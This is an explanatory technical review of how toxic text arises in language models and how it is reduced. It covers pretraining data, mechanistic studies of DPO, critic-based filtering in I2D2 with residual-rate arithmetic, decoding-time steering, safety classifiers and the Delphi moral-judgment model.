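Developers usually train a model further after its first round of training, called pretraining. Toxic text in the pretraining data may make the later training work better.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, tested this with OLMo-1B, a one-billion-parameter model. They trained several versions on the same amount of filtered web text, adding posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse, in steps from 0% to 25% of the data. They then tried several ways of making each version less toxic. One was steering, which shifts the model's internal activity away from a direction associated with toxicity while it writes. Another was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely. The table gives average Perspective scores,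 from 0 to 100, for continuations of RealToxicityPrompts.

| Treatment after pretraining | No 4chan data | 10% 4chan data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Instruction to be respectful | 31.0 | 24.8 |
| Training on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| DPO | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering | 24.8 | 20.1 |
| Strong steering | 13.3 | 7.1 |

The 4chan data made the untreated model much more toxic, but after each treatment it was less toxic than the clean model treated the same way. The benefit levelled off or reversed at around 10% to 15% 4chan data. The DPO result is the most convincing because both models then predicted ordinary text about equally well. Strong steering damaged the 4chan model's predictions more than the clean model's, so its low toxicity score there may partly reflect worse writing.

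Li and colleagues explain this with superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap. They measure the overlap of a concept *i* as the largest absolute dot product between its direction and any other, with all directions scaled to length 1:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

If toxicity is rare in the training data, the direction that represents it inside the model may overlap heavily with those of unrelated concepts, in which case pushing the model away from toxicity will disturb them too. In a toy network with 12 features and 4 dimensions, adding more examples of a rare feature reduced its overlap with other features. Simple classifiers also told toxic from harmless text more accurately when they used the internal activity of an OLMo-1B model trained with 4chan data than when they used that of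 one trained without it.

The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of toxicity. The models with more 4chan data were also trained on more text in total, and forum posts differ from filtered web pages in more than toxicity. A comparison with polite forum posts would show whether the toxicity itself caused the difference.

Filtering seems to work better against specialist knowledge than against toxicity. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) found that removing text related to biological threats kept that knowledge out of a model, even when someone later tried to train it back in. The paper suggests that, unlike toxicity, such knowledge is precise and comes from a small share of documents. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) adds that a model trained without toxic documents has still seen their words in other contexts. It has to tell these contexts apart to refuse toxic requests,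 and earlier studies found that models become worse at this when less of their training text is toxic.

I wouldn't conclude from this that developers should add abuse to their training data. Coalson and colleagues got very low toxicity by penalising toxic tokens, and DPO lowered it further in all three Pythia models they trained from scratch. Their method and Li's both keep toxic text in the training data, so the two studies agree that deletion alone is a weak remedy. Other researchers are trying to use such text safely. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) rewrites harmful documents to explain the harm, and *Teaching Models to Understand (but not Generate) High-risk Data* (2025) lets a model learn from toxic passages as input without training it to produce them. Timing may also matter, since *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (2026) found benefits from starting safety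 interventions within the first fifth of pretraining.

### Finding toxicity inside a network

Experiments on training data show that toxic text has an effect, but not how the network stores what it learned. An influential attempt to find out was Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, who studied the medium GPT-2. For each token, this model keeps a list of 1,024 numbers, called the residual stream, and each of its 24 layers adds something to it. Part of each layer is a block of 4,096 neurons. If *x* is the residual stream entering the block, then:

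block output = Σ mᵢvᵢ, where mᵢ = σ(x · kᵢ)

Each neuron has a key vector kᵢ, which determines what activates it, and a value vector vᵢ, which is what it adds to the stream. The function σ leaves large positive inputs almost unchanged and turns negative ones into small negative numbers. Lee and colleagues looked for toxic neurons in four steps:

1. They trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell toxic from non-toxic comments using only the final residual stream. It was 94% accurate, and its weights form a direction that points towards toxicity.
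2. They picked the 128 value vectors that point most nearly in the same direction.
3. They checked which tokens each vector promotes. A neuron multiplies the relative probability of a token *w* by exp(mᵢ e_w · vᵢ), where e_w is the vector for that token. If the exponent is 2, the token becomes about seven times as likely relative to a token the neuron doesn't affect. Some vectors promoted swear words, and one promoted "delusional", "hypocritical" and "arrogant".
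4. They subtracted a toxic vector from the final residual stream while the model wrote. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, subtracting the probe direction lowered the average toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.245. Subtracting a single value vector lowered it to 0.305.

The fourth step, the subtraction, is the important one because it shows that changing this direction changes the output. A probe alone can't show this, because it can pick up information that a network contains but never uses. The subtraction still doesn't show that these neurons are the usual source of toxic text.

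### What preference training changes

Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations, which lowered the toxicity score to 0.208. For a preferred continuation y⁺ and a rejected one y⁻, DPO minimises:

−log σ(β log [π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)] − β log [π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻)])

Here π is the probability under the model being trained, π₀ is the probability under the original model, β sets the strength, and σ is now the logistic function. The loss falls when the preferred continuation gains probability relative to the rejected one.

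After DPO, the toxic value vectors had hardly changed, but they were less active. Lee and colleagues concluded that DPO had made many tiny changes elsewhere in the model, which together shifted the residual stream so that it activated the toxic neurons less. To show that the model could still produce toxic text, they multiplied the key vectors of just seven toxic neurons by ten, which raised the toxicity score back to 0.458.

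Later work supports the claim that models keep the ability to produce toxic text after DPO, but not the claim that toxic neurons are central to how DPO reduces it. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set only the toxic neurons in the original models to their activity after DPO. If quieting these neurons were the main mechanism, this should have reproduced most of the reduction in toxicity. Changing the 256 most toxic neurons reproduced 24% of it in GPT-2 Medium, 16.5% in Mistral 7B, and about 3% in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B.

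Yang and colleagues found small changes across all the neurons instead. Slightly more than half moved the residual stream away from toxicity and the rest moved it towards toxicity, leaving a small net reduction. A neuron whose value vector points away from toxicity can still add toxicity, because when its activity is negative it adds the opposite of that vector. Copying the DPO model's activity for all the neurons that moved the stream away from toxicity reproduced most or all of DPO's effect, but this is a weak test because the neurons were chosen for moving in that direction. In a stronger test, which used no information from the DPO model, the researchers changed the activity of 55% of neurons by 1% in whichever direction should reduce toxicity. This reduced toxicity at least as much as DPO in all four models, though the text overlapped somewhat less with the reference text.

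*Projecting Out the Malice* reached a similar conclusion by switching off the 500 neurons with the most toxic value vectors. This lowered the toxicity score by only 0.08 in the medium GPT-2 and 0.04 in Qwen3-0.6B, because combinations of the remaining vectors can still promote toxic tokens. The paper instead proposes that all layers share a small set of toxic directions. In its test, a direction taken from a middle layer also promoted swear words when added to the first or last layer. The method ranks directions by how many words they promote from a list of bad words, so it is better suited to finding profanity than politely worded cruelty.

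Other researchers have reduced toxicity by intervening elsewhere. *CausalDetox* (2026) changes a small set of attention heads, the parts of a network that carry information between tokens. *Breaking Bad Tokens* (2025) uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks internal activity down into simpler features. Intervening on features found in the base version of Gemma also reduced toxicity in the instruction-tuned version, so tuning had evidently not erased them. Because interventions in several places work, the success of one doesn't prove that toxicity originates there.

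To compare training methods, Coalson and colleagues examined which tokens each layer of Pythia-1B promoted, using prompts where the base model's next word was toxic. In both the base model and the DPO model, toxic tokens began to gain probability around the tenth layer. The two models differed only in the last three layers, and DPO lowered the final probability only from 0.16 to 0.13. In the model trained with the token penalty, the probability did not exceed 0.004 in any layer. The penalty also made a smaller model, Pythia-410M, harder to attack. Adversarial text added to the prompt produced toxic output in 22% of cases, compared with 39% to 43% for the base and DPO versions.

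Most of this work is about DPO, and other methods may behave differently. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) compared six kinds of preference training and found that DPO often made preferences harder to read from a model's internal activity. Two other methods made them easier to read, and two left them largely unchanged. The effects depended partly on the model.

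### Why harmless prompts can lead to toxic text

A prompt that isn't rude can still make a rude word likely. One of Lee and colleagues' examples is "So I'm starting to think she's full of". Few words commonly complete this phrase, and GPT-2's most likely next word is a swear word. After DPO, "it" and "herself" were more likely than the swear word, which still ranked third.

Opening quotation marks may work in a similar way, because they signal that someone is about to speak, and quoted speech is often ruder than the prose around it. This explanation is only plausible, because Gehman and colleagues noticed the pattern by reading prompts that had led every model to produce toxic text. Testing it would mean removing the quotation marks and sampling again. They also found that at least 10% of these prompts came from unreliable news sites or from banned or quarantined forums, so some may contain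 subtler cues about the kind of text that usually follows.

Models write toxic text much more often after a toxic opening, so if random sampling happens to produce a toxic word after a harmless prompt, the rest of the text is much more likely to be toxic.

Zhang and colleagues found in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* that prompts singling out a specific person or group were more likely to get toxic responses. They estimated how much each word in a prompt contributed to the output, and nouns dominated among the most influential words. This is hard to interpret without knowing how often nouns occurred, because they are common in any prompt.

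Templates allow a cleaner comparison because researchers can change the group named in a prompt and keep the rest of the sentence the same. *Analyzing the Safety of Japanese Large Language Models in Stereotype-Triggering Prompts* (2025) found that prompts about nationality and religion got more toxic responses in all the models it tested. Questions also led to higher scores than statements, and requests for negative opinions led to higher scores than requests for positive ones.

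Some of this difference may come from the classifier, since toxicity classifiers tend to overrate the toxicity of text that mentions a minority. A response that repeats the group's name could score higher than the same response about another group. Researchers could check this by swapping the group names in the responses and scoring them again. If the scores changed, at least part of the gap would come from the classifier.

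## How critic models filter generated text

Further training lowered the rate of toxic text in the experiments above but never brought it to zero. A developer can also leave the generator unchanged, generate more text than they need, and use a critic model to filter the output. I2D2 combines this kind of filtering with retraining.

### A critic trained on 10,000 human verdicts

I2D2's critic follows a design from West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*. They wanted a large collection of everyday cause-and-effect statements to train a small model. GPT-3 wrote 165,000 short events, such as "X starts running", and completed each in seven ways, for example with a result ("X gets in shape") or something X needed beforehand. Removing duplicates left 6.5 million statements. Crowdworkers accepted 78.5% of a sample, rejected 18.7% and gave no judgement on the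 rest.

The researchers then collected accept-or-reject verdicts on about 10,000 statements, one verdict each. They trained a critic on 8,000 of them and kept the others for choosing settings and testing. The critic was RoBERTa-Large, a model with 354 million parameters that classifies text instead of writing it. It scores each statement, and the researchers discarded those below a threshold. If P(x | q) is the generator's probability of writing text *x* after prompt *q*, the filtered output follows

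P′(x | q) ∝ P(x | q) × A(x)

where A(x) is 1 if the critic accepts *x* and 0 if it doesn't. A bad text that the critic accepts doesn't become any rarer. Its share actually grows, because the collection around it has shrunk.

West and colleagues tried four thresholds. The first three columns are their results, and the last two follow from them.

| Statements left | People accept | People reject | Bad statements removed | Good statements kept |
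|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5 million (no filter) | 78.5% | 18.7% | 0% | 100% |
| 5.1 million | 88.4% | 9.5% | 60% | 88% |
| 4.4 million | 91.5% | 6.8% | 75% | 79% |
| 3.0 million | 95.3% | 3.8% | 91% | 56% |
| 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.7% | 94% | 47% |

In the last row, about 1.22 million statements were bad before filtering (18.7% of 6.5 million) and about 0.07 million afterwards (2.7% of 2.5 million), so the filter removed 94% of them. The number of good statements fell from 5.10 million to 2.41 million, so the filter kept 47% of those. These figures are estimates because people labelled only a sample. Given sampling error alone, the share of bad statements removed could be anywhere from about 92% to 96%.

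Each stricter threshold removes more good statements for every bad one than the last. The mildest threshold removed about 0.7 million bad statements and 0.6 million good ones. Cutting the set from 3.0 to 2.5 million statements removed roughly ten good ones for every bad one.

The strict filter still improved the model trained on the collection. People accepted 78.4% of what GPT-2 XL wrote after training on all the statements, and 87.5% after training on only the 2.5 million best. The share of statements that were clearly different from one another also rose, from 68% to 80%.

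A critic of this kind can catch errors that can't be detected from any single word or phrase. One bad statement paired "X cannot find his shirt" with the result "X is wearing a shirt", though each half is fine on its own. Average precision measures how well the critic ranks good statements above bad ones, and a random ranking would score 79.3. The critic's score fell from 94.0 to 87.1 when the researchers prevented it from using the relation between the two halves.

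None of this measures harm, but West and colleagues read 100 generated statements and found one with adult content and nothing else seriously harmful. One case in 100 is compatible with a true rate between about 0.03% and 5%, so the check rules out a very toxic collection but little else.

### I2D2 step by step

West and colleagues relied on GPT-3 to write the statements. Bhagavatula and colleagues wanted to know whether the much weaker GPT-2 XL could do the job with a critic's help. Their method has five steps:

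1. **Prompts.** They collected 39,000 concepts, of which 26,000 were noun phrases ("bicycle") and 13,000 were goals ("get better at chess"). GPT-3 helped to extend this list but wrote none of the statements. A program turned each noun phrase into openings such as "A bicycle has", and put "In order to", "Before you", "After you" or "While you" in front of each goal. After dropping openings that GPT-2 XL found very improbable, they had 1.6 million.
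2. **Constrained decoding.** Left alone, GPT-2 XL tends to ramble, repeat itself or tell a story. The researchers used NeuroLogic Decoding, a search method that looks for the continuation *y* of an opening *x* with the highest value of P(y | x) − λ Σ (1 − c(y)). Each c(y) is 1 if the text meets a constraint and 0 if it doesn't, and λ is a large penalty. The constraints allowed at most one word from a list that includes "of" and "in", and no connecting words such as "because". They kept ten statements per opening.
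3. **Training the critic.** Crowdworkers labelled about 12,000 statements as true, false, garbled or "don't know", and the researchers trained RoBERTa-Large to recognise the valid ones.
4. **Filtering.** The critic scored the generated statements and discarded the majority.
5. **Retraining.** The researchers trained GPT-2 XL on the statements that survived, then generated and filtered again. They did this twice.

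The share of true statements before filtering rose from 45% to 58% after the first retraining and 62% after the second. People judged over 90% of a sample of 1,000 statements from the filtered collection to be valid. The generator had therefore learned only part of the critic's standard, and its output still needed a lot of filtering after two rounds.

Step 2 also filters text, although the researchers chose its constraints for style. The forbidden connecting words include "he", "she", "they" and "my". Remarks about a particular person often need one of these, so the constraints may well have kept out some abuse before the text reached the critic.

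### What a truth filter does to toxic text

Nobody trained I2D2's critic to recognise toxicity, so it removes toxic statements only when they are also false, garbled or impossible to verify.

The critic rejects a fair number of toxic statements, including stereotypes that it correctly classifies as false. It should also reject a string of swear words, which the crowdworkers would have labelled as garbled, and probably an insult that makes no checkable claim.

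Other kinds of toxic statements can pass the critic. A contemptuous remark may be accurate, as in "Drunks smell of stale beer" (an invented example, like the others here). A stereotype may be false but widely believed. The critic learned from the judgments of 168 crowdworkers, mostly English speakers from the US, and if enough of them believe something about another group, the critic will tend to accept it. Cruel advice can also pass if it works. "In order to keep a child quiet, you can frighten it" is true as a statement about means and ends. A third of I2D2's concepts are goals, which tend to produce statements of this form.

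Retraining could make these cases more common, because every toxic statement that the critic accepts becomes an example for the generator to imitate.

Bhagavatula and colleagues write in their limitations section that the critic "is able to filter out most toxic generations", but neither the experiments nor the appendix measures toxicity before and after filtering. The Delphi estimate of 1.3% can't show how much toxic text the critic removed, since there is no matching estimate for the unfiltered text.

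The critic may well have filtered out most toxic statements, but it discarded most of the statements overall, so this doesn't show that it lowered the rate of toxic text. A critic that discarded 60% of the statements at random would also filter out most toxic ones, and the rate would stay the same. Other researchers could test whether the critic lowers the rate, because Bhagavatula and colleagues released the critic, the collection and the labelled statements for each of the three rounds. They would need to generate a fresh batch of statements, have people label the toxic ones, and compare the rates before and after the critic.

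### The residual rate

Whether a filter lowers the rate depends on how much good text it removes as well as how much bad text. Let *p* be the share of bad text at the start, *r* the share of the bad text that the critic removes, and *f* the share of the good text that it removes. Then:

Residual rate = p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Here *r* is the critic's sensitivity and 1 − *f* is its specificity. Suppose 40 of 1,000 texts (4%) are bad, and the critic removes 90% of the bad texts and 50% of the good ones. This leaves 4 bad texts and 480 good ones, so the residual rate is 4/484, or 0.83%. The number of bad texts falls tenfold, but the rate falls only about fivefold because the collection shrinks by about half. A developer who needs a million texts after this filter has to generate about 2.1 million.

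The formula is easier to use with odds, meaning the number of bad texts for each good one:

Residual odds = initial odds × (1 − r) / (1 − f)

In the example, the filter multiplies the odds by 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. When bad text is rare, the odds and the rate are nearly equal, so the filter also multiplies the rate by about 0.2, whatever the exact starting rate. The strictest filter of West and colleagues removed 94% of the bad statements, which would have cut the odds of a bad statement by a factor of 18 if it had kept all the good ones. It also removed some good statements, so the odds fell by a factor of 8.5.

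The odds don't change if *r* equals *f*, and they go up if *r* is smaller. For example, if a truth critic removes 60% of the harmless statements (*f*) but only 40% of the toxic ones (*r*), because the toxic ones are true more often, a toxicity rate of 2% rises to 3% even though the number of toxic statements falls. This could plausibly happen in I2D2. Only 45% of the first round's statements were true, so a kind of toxic statement that people call true 60% of the time would probably pass the critic more often than average.

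The value of *r* is also an average over different kinds of bad text. Suppose that 30 of the 40 bad texts contain slurs and 10 are cruel but politely worded, and that a critic removes 99% of the texts with slurs and 30% of the polite ones. About seven bad texts remain, nearly all of them polite. A second critic with the same strengths would remove only about a third of those, even if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. Adding more filters of the same type therefore helps less than their individual test scores suggest.

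### Steering the generator away from toxic text

If toxicity is the concern, a filter that detects toxicity makes more sense. Several methods apply one at each token as the generator writes, so the developer doesn't have to throw away finished texts.

The simplest method is a list of banned words, whose probability the software sets to zero. PPLM (Plug and Play Language Models), a more elaborate method from 2020, attaches a small toxicity classifier to the generator's internal state. Before each token, the software computes how small changes to that state would alter the classifier's output, shifts the state in the less toxic direction, and then draws the token. These extra computations make PPLM slow.

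Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, filtered by moral acceptability instead. They took verbs such as "steal", "lie", "love" and "help", put them into questions like "Should I lie?", and had a version of the language model BERT turn each question into a list of numbers. They then looked for the single direction along which these lists differed most. It accounted for about a quarter of the variation and ran from things one should do to things one shouldn't, so they called it the moral direction. The score of any phrase is its position along this direction:

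score(u) = u · m

where *u* is the phrase's list of numbers and *m* is the moral direction. The researchers rescaled the scores so that "killing people" gets −1. "Killing time" gets 0.4, so the method is doing more than looking up verbs. The scores correlated well with yes-or-no answers from 29 students (0.78) and 234 crowdworkers (0.79).

To filter GPT-2's output, Schramowski and colleagues scored the text so far together with each candidate for the next token and removed candidates that scored below a threshold. They always kept at least five candidates, even if these scored below the threshold, so that the model could continue. The table gives the chance that at least one of several generated texts is toxic, as scored by Perspective API. The researchers recalculated the first three rows from the data of the 2020 RealToxicityPrompts study and produced the others themselves.

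| Method | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 2020 data | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.87 |
| Banned words, 2020 data | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| PPLM, 2020 data | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.49 |
| GPT-2, new run | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Moral direction, threshold 0 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.31 |
| Moral direction, threshold 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.06 | 0.29 |

Banning words hardly helped, since GPT-2 can be toxic without them. The moral direction may be a better method than PPLM, but its lead is smaller than it first appears because the two had different starting points. In the new run, unfiltered GPT-2 was already far less toxic on prompts than in the 2020 data, probably partly because the researchers drew ten continuations per prompt instead of 25. Relative to each method's own starting point, the moral direction with threshold 0 cut the toxicity figure for non-toxic prompts by 76%, and PPLM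 cut it by 64%. Without a prompt, both cut it by 84%.

Some of its scores are also odd. "Eating meat" scores −0.6, although the crowdworkers' average was 0.8 on the same scale, and "helping old people" scores only 0.1. A threshold of 0 would therefore steer a generator away from text such as meat recipes. The result also depends on the choice of verbs. With randomly chosen verbs, the scores correlated only moderately or not at all with people's answers.

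### Self-detoxifying decoding

A later method does without a second model. Ko, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Can Become Strong Self-Detoxifiers*, ran about two million human-labelled online comments through the generator itself and recorded its internal state at the end of each. From the average state for toxic comments, the average for non-toxic ones and the spread around them, they calculated a boundary between the two. During writing, the software measures how far each candidate token would put the text on the safe side of this boundary, and adjusts the probabilities:

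new probabilities = softmax(logits + β × π)

The logits are the generator's raw scores for the candidates, π is the distance from the boundary rescaled to sum to 1 over all candidates, and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A larger β steers the generator more strongly. In one example, a hostile prompt ended in "I wish you", and steering lowered the probability of "die" as the next word from 3% to 0.3%.

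The table shows the results at the strongest setting. The toxic rate is again the chance of at least one toxic text in 25, and lower perplexity means more natural text, as measured by a larger model. The hard prompts are ones that reliably led the models in the 2020 study to write toxic text.

| Model and prompts | Toxic rate before | Toxic rate after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
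| GPT-2 Large, non-toxic prompts | 0.191 | 0.008 | 6.6 | 12.1 |
| Llama 2 7B, non-toxic prompts | 0.190 | 0.021 | 5.1 | 7.6 |
| Llama 2 7B, hard prompts | 0.974 | 0.447 | 5.3 | 7.2 |

The method worked better on an instruction-tuned model, lowering the toxic rate of Llama 3.1 8B on the hard prompts from 0.892 to 0.171. Ko and colleagues suggest that the internal states of such a model separate toxic from harmless text more clearly. The method increased computing time modestly, from 2.1 to 2.9 hours for GPT-2 Large. The main competing method, which uses a separate reward model, took 5.5 hours.

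These figures probably overstate the method's effectiveness somewhat. The labelled comments came from Jigsaw, which also runs Perspective API, so the filter and the judge learned similar definitions of toxicity.

Adding a list of 403 banned words lowered toxicity much further. For Llama 2 on the hard prompts, the average of the highest toxicity score per prompt fell from 0.426 to 0.178. However, perplexity rose from 7.2 to 19.7, so the text became much less natural. The ban can also block harmless text about minorities that contains some of the listed words, a problem perplexity doesn't measure.

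Published comparisons of these methods need careful reading. PPLM almost certainly doesn't make models more toxic, yet two comparisons give it a higher toxic rate than the unmodified GPT-2 Large. Ko and colleagues report 0.240 against 0.191, and *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* (2025) reports 0.518 against 0.254. Ko and colleagues took the PPLM result from an earlier paper and warn that Perspective may have changed since. The other comparison also ranks GPT-2 as more toxic after further training on non-toxic text, which contradicts the direct experiment described earlier. Comparing old scores with a new baseline would explain both results.

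Fluency comparisons have the same problem. PPLM has a perplexity of 32.6 in both papers, but the unmodified GPT-2 Large has 6.6 in one and 25.6 in the other. PPLM therefore seems to make the text much less fluent in the first paper and only slightly less fluent in the second.

Researchers continue to reduce the fluency lost in detoxification. *Learning Tractable Distributions Of Language Model Continuations* uses a simpler statistical model to estimate how a text will continue. This lowered the toxic rate of GPT-2 Large from 0.254 to 0.015 and raised perplexity only from 25.6 to 29.8. *DSCD* (2025) locates the layers that make each token more toxic and counteracts them, with one mode for speed and another for stronger detoxification. *CausalDetox* computes a separate correction for each prompt.

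Steering always returns a text, which is useful in a chatbot. Discarding has an advantage for building a dataset because it leaves the remaining texts exactly as the generator wrote them, whereas steering can alter even harmless texts.

### Current safety classifiers as filters

Developers can now filter finished texts with open classifiers instead of training their own critic. Meta's Llama Guard, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard and Google's ShieldGemma label a chatbot's reply as safe or unsafe, and many of these models are small language models. They cover much more than toxicity, including dangerous instructions and privacy violations.

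In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) compared 33 such systems, none of which they had built. Their test of replies uses 1,000 harmful replies and 300 harmless ones. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, Lenin, Sangameswaran and Preetham S (2026) report error rates for their own classifier, which has only 0.8 billion parameters. The last column applies the odds formula to these results.

| Classifier | Test set | Bad text removed | Good text removed | Odds of bad text fall by a factor of |
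|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 1,300 clear-cut replies | 95.8% | 0.0% | 24 |
| PolyGuard | 1,300 clear-cut replies | 94.3% | 0.3% | 17 |
| Ministral 3B | 1,300 clear-cut replies | 96.1% | 6.9% | 24 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | XSTest-Response | 93.6% | 5.4% | 15 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | Aegis 2.0 | 92.1% | 27.0% | 9 |
| HaloGuard 2.0 | WildGuardTest | 69.9% | 4.9% | 3 |

Ministral 3B is a general-purpose model that the researchers simply asked for a verdict. It matches Qwen3Guard in the last column but discards 7% of the good text. That loss may not matter to someone who can generate more text, but it would annoy chatbot users.

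The same classifier can cut the odds of bad text fifteenfold on one test set and only threefold on another, so the choice of test matters at least as much as the choice of classifier. Waibl and colleagues tested only clear cases, which helps to explain the excellent results. Even if a classifier makes no errors on 300 harmless replies, its true error rate on such replies could be as high as about 1%. HaloGuard's results may also somewhat overstate its accuracy, because its developers created part of the training data after studying its mistakes on these test sets, although they kept the test items out of that data.

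Lenin and colleagues describe three ways in which a classifier removes good text. It may block text on a sensitive topic, such as an explanation of how to defend against malware. It may flag a harmless use of a word, such as "coke" for the drink. Or it may classify the prompt instead of the reply. This third error was severe in their first version, which handled only 13.9% of cases correctly when they paired a safe and an unsafe reply to the same prompt. A classifier that makes this error is a poor filter for generated text because it discards polite refusals along with harmful answers.

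Reducing over-blocking without letting more bad text through is hard. In one experiment, the developers added 19,033 borderline replies labelled as safe to the training data. This halved the share of good text that the classifier removed, but also lowered the share of bad text it caught by 17 percentage points. They had more success with pairs of similar replies to the same prompt, one safe and one unsafe.

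Some of the errors attributed to a classifier come from the test instead. Lenin and colleagues reviewed 3,107 cases in which an intermediate version of HaloGuard disagreed with the test labels. They blamed the classifier in two thirds of the cases, and in the rest they thought the label was wrong or the test followed a different policy. They were judging their own product, but the problem is real, because people disagree about what counts as unsafe text.

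Users of Qwen3Guard can choose whether its middle category, "controversial", counts as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). *RealGuard* (2026) tested the version with 4 billion parameters on user requests. It reports F1 scores, which combine the share of unsafe texts that a classifier catches with the share of flagged texts that are in fact unsafe. Switching from strict to loose mode raised the score on ToxicChat from 69 to 83 and lowered it on Aegis from 91 to 76. Neither mode is better in general, because the two test sets use different standards for what is unsafe. The choice of standard matters even more with OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, which comes without a default policy. *AprielGuard* (2025) had to supply one for its comparison, so the result partly measures how well that policy fits the test.

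A developer who wants to set a threshold also needs calibrated scores. If a classifier gives many texts a 90% chance of being unsafe, about 90% of them should be unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) found that WildGuard and Qwen3Guard did worse on calibration than on sorting safe from unsafe text. Llama Guard 3 and 4 correctly allowed 95% and 93% of harmless prompts that sound harmful, but lagged on test sets that mix safe and unsafe text.

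The ranking can change completely with the subject. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested three classifiers on medical questions. Llama Guard 3 1B and ShieldGemma 2B each blocked over 98% of the harmful questions, but also blocked 6.4% and 1.3% of ordinary clinical questions, respectively. OpenAI's moderation service blocked almost no ordinary questions but caught only 46% of the harmful ones. Yet in the comparison by Lenin and colleagues, which covers general chatbot replies, larger versions of ShieldGemma had the lowest average scores.

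None of these numbers can be applied directly to a collection like I2D2's. Waibl and colleagues left hate speech, the category closest to toxic text, out of their test of replies, and the other test sets consist of answers to users rather than one-line statements about things like bicycles and dogs. A developer would have to measure *r* and *f* on the generator's own output by having people label random samples of both the discarded and the surviving texts. The sample of surviving texts needs to be large, because at a residual rate of 0.83%, a thousand of them contain only about eight bad ones.

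## How Delphi judges moral acceptability, and where it fails

Having people label a large sample of generated text is slow and expensive, so Bhagavatula and colleagues used Delphi instead. This only works if Delphi's judgements resemble people's. Its developers measured how well it predicts crowdworkers' moral judgements, and other researchers have since audited it.

### Training on 1.7 million judgements

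Delphi started as T5-11B, a Google model that takes text as input and produces text as output. Researchers first tuned it on six sets of common-sense questions, then on the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million moral judgements compiled from older datasets. The common-sense stage made little difference. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, a version trained without it distinguished bad situations from others with 93.3% accuracy, compared with 93.5% for Delphi.

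| Source | What it contains | Items in the Norm Bank |
|---|---|---|
| Social Chemistry | Rules of thumb, such as that running a blender at 5 a.m. is rude | 1,449,134 |
| Moral Stories | Short stories with a moral and an immoral version of an action | 144,000 |
| Social Bias Frames | Social media posts labelled for offensiveness | 28,242 |
| ETHICS | Clear-cut everyday acts, labelled right or wrong | 20,948 |

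The remaining 28,296 items are pairs of actions from a fifth dataset, Scruples, and the task is to pick the more acceptable action in each pair. The developers no longer treat such comparisons as an intended use of Delphi.

The total of 1.7 million overstates how many separate judgements people made. Social Chemistry contains about 292,000 rules of thumb, and the developers turned each one into several items by adding the background situation, rephrasing it as a question or reversing its verdict. Moral Stories also builds on norms from Social Chemistry. Social Chemistry's situations came from two Reddit forums, an advice column and a collection of very short stories, so they are mostly about family, friends, flatmates and work.

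Only Social Bias Frames deals directly with offensive text, and it makes up 1.7% of the items. The developers put a phrase such as "saying that…" or "posting…" before each post and labelled the result bad if annotators had found the post offensive or lewd.

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, describe the likely training objective. For situations sₙ and human judgements jₙ, training minimises

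−Σ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

where p is the probability that the model gives to the judgement. Suppose 70 of 100 annotators reject an act and 30 accept it. The loss is then lowest when the model gives rejection a probability of 70%. A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the split of opinion among its annotators. As Talat and colleagues point out, this is also the most one can expect from it, since the labels come from one population at one time.

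### Two ways to ask for a verdict

In the free-form mode, the user enters a situation, such as "helping a friend spread fake news". Delphi classifies it as good, discretionary (up to the individual) or bad, and returns a short phrase, such as "it's bad". The verdict can change with the context. Delphi judges that "killing a bear" is wrong, that killing one to save a child is okay, and that killing one to please a child is wrong.

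In the yes/no mode, the user enters a claim and Delphi predicts whether society would agree with it. For "women cannot be scientists", it returns "no, women can".

Training this second mode required claims that people reject, but Social Chemistry mostly contains rules that people endorse. The developers therefore used a largely automatic procedure to reverse the verdict in each rule. For example, "It is kind to protect the feelings of others" became "it is rude to protect the feelings of others", with "no" as the correct answer. This produced 478,000 yes/no items, split evenly between the two answers.

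The method takes little effort, but it produces false claims of one kind, in which the verdict doesn't fit the act. A model can spot most of these by judging the act and checking whether the verdict matches. It gets much less practice with claims that contain no verdict, such as "bicycles usually have three wheels", and most of the statements that GPT-2 XL wrote for I2D2 contain no verdict.

### How accurate it is on familiar data

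The developers tested Delphi on Norm Bank items kept out of training. For the middle column, they merged "good" and "discretionary" into one class.

| | Free-form, three classes | Free-form, two classes | Yes/no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 80.4% | 93.5% | 98.0% |
| GPT-3 with 30 examples in its prompt | 49.9% | 68.9% | 82.2% |
| Always giving the most common answer | 40.6% | 66.1% | 50.0% |

The two-class figure is the most relevant for counting bad text, because about two thirds of Delphi's errors on three classes are between good and discretionary, and these don't affect the count.

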